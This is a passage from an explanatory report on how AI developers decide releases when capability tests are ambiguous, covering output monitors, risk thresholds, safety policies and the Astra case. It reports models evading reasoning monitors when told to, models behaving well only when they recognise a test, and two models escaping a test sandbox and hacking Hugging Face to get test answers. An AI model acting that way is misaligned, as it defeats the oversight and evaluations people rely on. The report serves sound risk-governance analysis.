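Provisional safeguards reduce the harm from a miss. If filters prevent 90% of the harm that a dangerous model would do, the harm from a miss falls from 100 to 10, and the cut-off rises to 9.1%. The 90% estimate could easily be wrong, but in this example preventing only 15% of the harm would be enough to justify releasing a cleared model, because its 1.2% chance of being dangerous was only just above the old cut-off. To justify releasing a model after an alarm, the filters would have to prevent nearly 98%. A company should therefore be much more suspicious of its own safeguard estimates when a capability test has raised an alarm.

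A monitor that checks the model's answers as it writes them is one such safeguard, and the developer can set its error rate in advance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, start with a score from a separate model that estimates how safe the answer is so far. The monitor raises an alarm if the score ever falls below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the developer takes *n* answers known to be safe, tries different values, and keeps the strictest one for which

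(number of false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate

With 199 safe answers in the calibration data and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off can allow up to nine false alarms among those answers. The long-run rate will then be at most 5% on average, as long as real use resembles the calibration data. The same method can control the miss rate instead.

Calibration controls only the false-alarm rate, and the share of bad outputs a monitor misses depends on the quality of its score. When Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor on two sets of harmful material, the false-alarm rate stayed under control on both. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers with a scorer trained for that task, but under 80% with a general-purpose one. In a test on mathematics with a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated scorer caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while a signal the model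 already produces caught about half.

Because malicious users are rare, most of a monitor's alarms would be false even if it met its 5% target exactly. Attackers cause a different problem, because they try to write requests unlike anything in the calibration data.

The remaining option is more testing. If a second test, as good as the first and with independent errors, also cleared the model, the probability of danger would fall from 1.2% to 0.26%. That is well below the 0.99% cut-off, so a full release would be reasonable. But if the second test misses the same dangers as the first, as similar benchmarks may, the probability stays close to 1.2%.

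Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a simple way to decide whether more testing is worth the money, though their data come from chemistry and materials science. They used existing results to decide only the clear cases and took a direct measurement for the rest. Wrong decisions fell from 1.19% to 0.027% for one toxicity question and from 20.3% to 0.128% for one materials property. The extra measurements were worth the money if each cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision in the first case, or 20.7% in the second.

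Those limits are close to the share of decisions that the extra measurements corrected, so the rule is easy to apply to other cases. If a follow-up evaluation would correct one release decision in ten, it is worth up to a tenth of what a wrong decision costs. For a wrong decision that costs $100 million, that would justify a $10 million evaluation, several times the price of the laboratory trial with novices. However, it is hard to know in advance how many decisions an evaluation would correct.

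### Numerical limits on risk

A company or regulator can express acceptable risk as a number, such as a maximum chance of a disaster per year. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. But the same capability can be far more dangerous in a product with weak filters than in one with strong filters.

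*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies state the likelihood and severity of harm they are willing to accept. Companies could compare each model's estimated risk with that limit directly, or use the limit indirectly, for instance to set capability thresholds. Indirect use seems more realistic for now, because a direct comparison needs a risk estimate for every model, and the evidence on biological weapons shows how hard it is to produce even one.

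Few companies have gone far in stating their risk tolerance in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 0% on whether it does so fully, because its framework mentioned a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths without saying what probability counts as non-trivial.

Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes how his team at Anthropic tried to set a threshold. They first tried to define danger as a combination of certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability, but couldn't defend the combinations. They then measured how often a model succeeded at sabotage in single interactions with an overseer watching, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and worked backwards from the results to a threshold.

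To keep the chance of even one undetected sabotage below 10% over 100,000 interactions, the rate of undetected sabotage has to be below about one in a million. Confirming that directly would take close to three million clean tests. If overseers catch 99% of attempts, the model can attempt sabotage up to about once in 10,000 interactions, and confirming that takes roughly 28,000 tests. Oversight makes the claim much easier to test, but someone then has to verify the 99% detection rate.

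A newer proposal would limit training progress instead of the risk from a particular model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

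Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. One drawback is that it leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Lorica (2026) points in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

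Another comparison in Kaplan's article shows both errors at once. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. If danger follows capability, stopping GPT-4.5 would be a false alarm and letting o3 through would be a miss. Moving the limit can't correct both errors, because any limit on loss that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5.

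Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He thinks a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Alongside loss, he would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to measure, so they bring back the errors that made a simple number attractive.

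Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. They support a limit anyway because they think it is already clear that AI development should slow down. Like the developer who would hold the model back whatever the test result, someone with that view has less reason to care exactly where the limit sits.

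### Does a possible catastrophe outweigh every false alarm?

The case for ignoring false alarms is roughly that a delayed product is a nuisance the company can fix by releasing it later, while a disaster that kills millions of people or permanently takes control away from humanity can't be undone. On this view, C_M is so large that the cut-off is practically zero, and careful accounting of false alarms is a distraction.

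Much of this is right. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the calculation above favours holding back even a model that has passed a fairly good test. The case is stronger when a release can't be undone. A company that holds a model back today can still release it next month with better evidence, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. That favours a stricter cut-off for publishing weights than for offering a hosted service that the company can switch off.

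Treating the harm from a miss (C_M) as infinite rules out every release, including small improvements to models that have been in use for years, because no finite number of tests can bring the probability of danger to exactly zero. Very large finite ratios have nearly the same effect. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of danger of about one in a million, and no current evaluation can show that the probability is that low.

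Defenders of the objection can answer that they aren't worried about one-in-a-million risks. They think the risk from the most capable models is several percent or more, and at that level even a moderate ratio of the harm from a wrong release to the harm from a wrong delay is enough to justify holding back. That is a good answer, but it gives up the original claim. The argument now depends on an estimate of the probability, and false alarms can make that estimate wrong, so they matter again.

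Another approach skips the calculation and treats some risks as intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing the risk. An inspector can usually tell whether an object is a landmine, but judging whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon depends on fallible tests. The same paper says the phrase lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Evaluators therefore still have to decide which models are dangerous, even if a red line already determines what happens to those models.

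The most important reply is that delay also carries risks. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, makes this point about drugs. Newspapers can name the victims when regulators approve a bad drug, but people who die because regulators rejected a good one go unnoticed, in what the piece calls an "invisible graveyard". The piece is advocacy, and drug delays aren't evidence about AI. But if a safe model would help defenders fix software flaws or develop vaccines, holding it back might slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe too.

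Suppose that releasing a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing some catastrophe, and that withholding a safe one raises the chance of the same catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm from releasing the dangerous model is then 100 times the expected harm from withholding the safe one, whether the catastrophe kills a thousand people or everyone, because its size cancels out of the ratio. If withholding the safe model raises the chance by only one in a million, the ratio is 100,000. So the disagreement should be about how much protection the world loses during a delay, which nobody has measured. The loss is probably very small for a delay of a few weeks if trusted defenders already have access.

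Delay can also create risks. Larsen and colleagues note that if developers keep improving their methods while a limit is in force, they could make a sudden leap when it ends, or somebody could steal the unused advances. Larsen and colleagues still think the extra time is worthwhile, unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay.

Sometimes the best decision is clear even when the numbers behind it are uncertain. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) multiplies the odds of a bad case by the cost ratio, then checks whether the best decision stays the same across the plausible range of that product. For the test in the worked case, following the result is best whenever the product is between 0.125 and 4.5. An evaluator who puts the probability of a bad case between 2% and 10%, and the cost ratio between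 10 and 30, gets a range of 0.2 to 3.3, so following the result is best throughout.

When the possible harm from a miss spans a wider range, uncertainty about it tends to favour caution. If there is a 90% chance that the harm is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, the average is 118, of which the unlikely case contributes 100, and the developer should hold back even a cleared model. Uncertainty about the numbers is therefore a reason for a strict threshold here, though people often cite it as an argument against one.

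### Where the calculation fails

The rule depends on the test's sensitivity, and a single figure may be wrong for the models that matter most. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models overall but only 20% of those that recognise the test and deliberately behave well. For a model that can do this, passing the test lowers the probability that it is dangerous only from 5% to 4.5%. Evaluators who use the overall figure will believe the probability has fallen to 1.2%.

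The rule also treats each release as a separate decision. If a developer releases 50 models, each with an independent 0.9% chance of being dangerous, every release meets the 0.99% cut-off, but there is a 36% chance that at least one model is dangerous. Risk can also build up unnoticed when developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that companies choose different baselines. If the baseline is always the previous model and each new model is allowed to be 1% riskier, the risk can rise by 64% over 50 releases, even though each increase looks small.

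The rule also doesn't determine whose costs count. A company bears most of the cost of delaying its product, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If the company counts only a tenth of the total harm from a miss, it will treat a true cost ratio of 100 as 10. Its cut-off will rise from 0.99% to 9.1%, so it will release the cleared model from the worked case, which has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, even though holding it back would cost less overall.

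## What should a company's safety commitments do when a test cannot say yes or no?

Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low but had not shown that the model was dangerous. OpenAI took a similar step with Astra in August 2026. Both companies were applying policies that set out what to do once a model crosses a threshold, but they couldn't determine from their tests whether it had.

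### If-then commitments

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on what it calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a given capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company has to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would apply to.

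OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its own policy. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified any.

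An if-then commitment is attractive because the company decides what to do before it knows which test result would suit it. This helps only if someone can tell whether the condition has been met. When no one can, the company needs a default, which determines which error it will make.

Suppose a company tests 100 models. Sixty are clearly below the line, 10 are clearly above it, and 30 are in the grey zone. Six of those 30 are really dangerous. (These figures are invented, and the clear cases are all correct.)

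| Default | Models restricted | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict unless danger is ruled out | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Restrict only if danger is shown | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A company that acts when a capability "cannot be ruled out" is following the policy in the table's first row. It accepts false alarms to avoid misses, and in this example that does less total harm if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

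A company also needs to say how low the probability of danger must be to count as "ruled out". By the cost-ratio rule, a company that sets the threshold at 5% is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1%, it is acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad. OpenAI's August statement about Astra gave no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the company was.

### Claude Opus 4

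ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It also covers theft of the model. Anthropic trained filters to block dangerous questions and answers. It also limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal because the file is very large.

Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards Anthropic activated. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to answer the question, and nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

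When each model is more capable than the last, a false alarm about one often helps a company prepare for the next. Even if the alarm was false for Opus 4, it may only have been early. Anthropic now treats much more capable models as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it would have needed the filters eventually. Adding them early gave it time to improve them, and by December 2025 they rarely interrupted real users.

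But the preparation took effort away from other work. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy and led the drafting of its third version. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on these few subjects deserved the attention it got. He also worries that the focus on protecting the model file led the company to neglect duller security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

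### Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

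On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Besides attacking a hardened browser and operating system, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test that didn't require it to find any. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The UK government's tests on a hardened network in December supported the rating. So the August precaution seems to have been a correct alarm, though the company couldn't prove it until a few weeks later.

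OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much computing and time the safeguards took. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it was checking. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra research jobs were still paused, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which restarted on 28 August. After a security incident in July, OpenAI had also stopped training its latest models for two weeks, so only part of the slowdown came from the doubts about Astra. Those doubts could have delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days, unless OpenAI would otherwise have released it before 7 August.

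Some uncertainty remained after OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security limits, but also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break the rules without being told to.

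Testers can get evidence about a model's hacking ability faster than about its ability in biology. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether an attack on a browser works, while the laboratory trial took months and was still inconclusive. A precaution about cyber ability may therefore last weeks, while one about biology can remain in place after the model it was meant for is no longer in use.

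### Had OpenAI already crossed its line in July?

In the July incident, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of their test environment during a cyber test, reached the internet through an unknown flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several outside experts who thought the incident met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said a plain reading of the policy supported that view.

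Johnson himself thought this was debatable, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough to meet the requirement for exploits "of all severity levels". The incident better fits the definition's alternative test, which requires a new kind of attack on a hardened target, but it is also debatable whether the attack was new and the target hardened.

Sol's later failures on AISI's hardest cyber range support OpenAI's decision to rate it High. The unreleased model is harder to judge. OpenAI didn't answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether either model met the standard, but promised a technical report. It later said that Astra wasn't involved and that its production safeguards would have prevented the hack. Those safeguards matter to users of the product, but the Critical threshold also covers models still in development.

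The experts had good reason to ask how OpenAI could rule out Critical for the unreleased model in July, because failing to rule it out was enough to trigger action on Astra two weeks later. They did not prove, however, that OpenAI had crossed the line.

An earlier dispute shows how much can depend on where a phrase appears in a policy. In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the required protections against the model misbehaving during internal use. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. In OpenAI's framework, that condition is in the description of the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards next to it. The 2025 critique of the framework had already marked this requirement "probably".

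### Why Anthropic changed its rules

Anthropic had planned that when a threshold was crossed, it would show the evidence to governments and other companies, hoping to persuade them to act too. It stopped relying on that plan in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Models came close to them, and the company often couldn't tell whether they had crossed. It could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same. This is a drawback of acting when danger can't be ruled out, because the company protects itself against missing a danger but has little evidence to show a sceptical government.

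Anthropic's two other reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some safeguards for later thresholds looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

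The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry. The company sets public goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and promises to grade its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as binding. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

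### The pressure to stay below the line

Karnofsky's first argument for the change is that the old rules put enormous pressure on the people assessing risk to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were good enough. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would badly damage the company and do little for the public. He says he felt the pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

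The effect is easy to work out. Let *K* be what the company loses by declaring that a model is over the line, and *M* what it loses itself if it says nothing and the model turns out to be dangerous. If *p* is the probability of danger, a company looking only at its own losses will declare when

*p* > *K* / *M*

Under this rule, unlike the earlier one, the company loses *K* even when the alarm is correct. Suppose *M* is 20. If declaring only means adding filters, for a loss of 1, the company will declare when the probability exceeds 5%. If it means a pause, for a loss of 15, the company will wait until the probability exceeds 75%. If the loss from the pause is 25, the company will never declare, however strong the evidence is. A harsh automatic consequence can therefore cause misses, even though the company adopted it to prevent them.

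Karnofsky also sees a wide gap between the point where a company can no longer show that risk is low and the point where it can convince others that risk is high. He thinks a company that paused alone in that gap would mostly seem to be "crying wolf", while its rivals recruited its staff and investors. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anybody can specify those circumstances well in advance.

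He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. For example, many teams had to cooperate to build the ASL-3 filters, and a public commitment got them to do it.

OpenAI's slowdown in August partly tests Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The slowdown lasted only weeks, but at least some observers saw it as responsible. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought that more researchers would have left without the slowdown, which suggests that ignoring a warning can also harm a company.

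But the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, so few people needed convincing that the danger was real, and OpenAI could meet the new security requirements fairly quickly. A year-long pause over ambiguous biology results would be a much harder test of Karnofsky's prediction.

### The case for keeping the promise anyway

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count". He expects people hurrying to release a model to find reasons why the rule doesn't apply, and sees preventing this as the purpose of committing in advance. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so,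 especially when a decision is pending, and thinks companies should accept some real drawbacks to keep to even a rule that now looks silly.

Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite or ignore a threshold if crossing it looks harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model is below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions this way. But this approach depends on the company's judgement, which written thresholds were meant to reduce reliance on.

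Karnofsky's argument also has a gap. If a costly consequence distorts the assessment, removing the consequence is only one remedy. Another is to have someone else make the assessment, and a third is to raise *M*, for example by fining companies that conceal a crossing. Removing the consequence suits Anthropic's interests best, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to ask for more evidence.

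Dropping the automatic pause may not remove the pressure either, since a company still wants to release its model. Months after Anthropic dropped the old rule, METR suspected that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI research. The evidence was ambiguous, so it gives the critics at most weak support.

Karnofsky is probably right that a promise nobody expects the company to keep does little good, and Mowshowitz is probably right that a company shouldn't be free to reinterpret its rules as a launch approaches. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can make its automatic consequences both milder and harder to avoid.

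### The rules at the end of 2026

Under version 3, Anthropic can continue developing a high-risk model, but it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, including how its safeguards compare with those of competitors. The August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July and covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, one of them somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic said it did not need to pause, given the safeguards described in the report.

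The report format handles doubt better than a yes-or-no threshold. Anthropic rated the risk that models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions as "low". Its arguments supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty. This small adjustment relies on the company knowing roughly how wrong it might be. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic did not notice models getting unintended internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review. He was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but now thinks they are valuable, partly because Anthropic admits mistakes like this in them.

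He is less happy with a change to the biology threshold. A model now meets it only if it can replace rare human expertise in developing a new weapon. This is clearer than the old wording, but it could miss a model that made such weapons easier to develop in some other way.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was working on a new safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says a framework to codify this is still in preparation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined the safeguards it uses in research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no rewritten framework among its posts from 7 October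 to 9 November, so the 2025 framework still seems to be in force, and OpenAI has continued to use its Critical rating.

That version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The exception guards against a false alarm in which one company pointlessly holds back something the world already has. But if the rival released its system because it missed a danger, the exception can lead other companies to repeat the mistake.

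### Four ways to handle the grey zone

Companies already use parts of the following designs, and they can combine them.

| Design | Error it mainly reduces | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Graded response | False alarms do less harm | Lighter safeguards let some misses through |
| Provisional safeguards with a review date | False alarms end sooner | Misses, if safeguards lapse by default |
| Same standard for relaxing as for tightening | Misses, if relaxing used to be easier; false alarms, if it used to be harder | Repeated reviews give a wrong clearance more chances |
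| Decision-maker separate from the evaluator | Misses caused by pressure on the evaluator | The decision-maker may feel the same pressure |

A graded response keeps the strongest measures for the clearest cases. In the invented example, 24 of the 30 grey-zone models are safe, so if a full pause on a safe model counts as a loss of 1, pausing all 30 is a loss of 24. If lighter safeguards do a tenth as much harm to a safe model's users and prevent 90% of the damage from a dangerous one, the total loss is 2.4 + 0.6*M*, where *M* is the loss from a miss. This is less than 24 as long as a miss is under 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that, the full pause is better. Graded responses therefore suit most grey-zone cases, but they aren't a complete answer for a possible catastrophe.

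OpenAI's response to Astra was graded in this sense. It stopped the work that didn't meet the new security requirements and let the rest continue. The 2025 framework's halt on all development applies to models that reach Critical, and in early August OpenAI knew only that Astra might reach that level.

A review date keeps a precaution from becoming permanent through neglect, but it matters a great deal whether the precaution then stays or lapses by default. If ASL-3 had expired after six months unless Anthropic could show that the risk was high, it would have ended in November 2025 without any new evidence that Opus 4 was safe. It seems better to keep the safeguards by default and require the company to publish what it has learned, what would let it relax them, and when it will review them again. When OpenAI released Astra, it said the safeguards would hinder users more than it ultimately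 intended and that it would keep recalibrating them, but the announcement gave no review date.

OpenAI has a similar rule for its internal monitors, with a much shorter deadline. When a monitor sends a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The deadline limits how long a possible danger can continue, and everyone knows before an alert arrives that the default is to pause.

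Evidence for relaxing a safeguard should certainly meet the same standard of quality as evidence for tightening one. If a company needs expert assessments and a written argument to add a safeguard, it shouldn't remove one because of a single quick test or a complaint from the sales team.

Using the same probability cut-off in both directions is riskier. Suppose the company reviews a dangerous model's safeguards every three months, and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. Over two years, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and one is enough to remove the safeguards. The company can avoid most of this risk by judging all the evidence together instead of acting on the latest result. Equal cut-offs are reasonable if it does this, but otherwise Mowshowitz's higher bar for loosening is the better rule.

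A company can also address his worry about pending decisions without freezing its policy, by applying any loosened threshold only to models it hasn't started testing. Evaluators could still correct a badly written rule, but they couldn't use the correction to release a model that had just crossed the old threshold.

Separating the decision from the evaluation addresses Karnofsky's worry most directly. An evaluator who has to say "over" or "under" knows that one answer stops the project. If the evaluator instead reports a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold, somebody else has to decide what to do and defend that decision. OpenAI's framework already partly separates the two. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. However, the leaders bear the commercial cost of a delay,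 so the pressure now falls on them instead of the evaluator.

The arrangement also needs evaluators with secure jobs. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders could do more of the work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in its governance, can request an external review of a Risk Report, but didn't for the August one. Anthropic requires such reviews only in certain circumstances. Karnofsky defends this caution, arguing that an outside reviewer could do serious damage with an unreasonable public verdict, and that the company couldn't easily answer without revealing secrets. This is a fair worry about false alarms, but it would also apply to a reviewer whose harsh verdict was correct.

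OpenAI halted the release of a later model in September. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from within the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups may well catch errors that OpenAI's staff would miss, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leaders still decide what to do about them.

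## How do false alarms and misses affect trust in evaluators and regulators?

Outside assessors can correct a company's mistakes only if people act on their findings. A run of false alarms or misses may make people stop listening. Researchers have little direct evidence about this for AI, but they have studied it for US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

### Do false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings?

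In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

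That is a large effect, but the study didn't record what anyone did after a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the statistical model didn't account for.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves.

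Respondents in counties with more false alarms didn't seem to know it. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio was above half in most areas. A county's actual ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their perceptions didn't predict what they did. Both relationships should appear if false alarms affect behavior by making people cynical. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result.

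*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) looked at whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, and found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual figure for their counties was almost 88%.

| Survey | Change in the odds of acting when the false-alarm ratio is 10 points higher | 95% interval |
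|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −28% to −7% |
| Lim and colleagues, first two surveys | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, last two surveys | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The intervals for the two studies don't quite overlap, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Lim and colleagues studied one region and included many people in mobile homes, whom the earlier survey left out. They also relied on people's memories of older warnings.

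Misses can reduce trust too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found in a regional survey that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. An agency that issues fewer warnings to protect its reputation may therefore damage it by missing more events. US forecasters have been missing more tornadoes while their false alarms have fallen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

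A laboratory experiment gives clearer evidence about cause and effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and describes the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate.

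People may also fail to take shelter for reasons unrelated to trust. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go.

Overall, a modest cry-wolf effect seems likely, but the evidence is too mixed to put a number on it.

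### What carries over to AI?

AI warnings are rarer than tornado warnings, and their main audience is companies and governments. A closer comparison may be the dam siren in the town of Carnation, which has repeatedly sounded false alarms. One resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real before leaving. This is an anecdote, but it shows how trust can fall when a hazard is rare and nearly every alarm is false.

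The bigger difference is that people soon find out whether a tornado came, but when a company restricts a model, the public usually can't tell whether the alarm was correct. Sceptics can therefore count even a correct alarm as false. An evaluator's reputation may then depend more on which events become public than on how often it is right. Even with tornadoes, people's impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the real ratio, so their impressions of AI evaluators are unlikely to be more accurate.

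A cry-wolf effect would also change the release calculation. Suppose a false alarm makes people 2% less likely to act on a later, correct alarm, and ignoring that later alarm does as much harm as a miss. The cost of a false alarm, C_FA, then includes 0.02 × C_M, and the cut-off for holding a model back can't fall below

0.02 / (0.02 + 1) ≈ 2%

This holds however large C_M is, as it did for the protection lost during a delay. But the 2% is invented, and an effect of 0.1% would lower the minimum cut-off to about 0.1%. The argument also assumes that a correct alarm will come later, and it leaves out the trust that a miss destroys. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) uses a similar mechanism in a model of flood warnings, where trust depends on the forecasts' recent record, but describes the effect as still debatable. Karnofsky's worry that a company pausing alone would seem to be "crying wolf" depends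 on the same uncertain effect.

### Who gains from an error?

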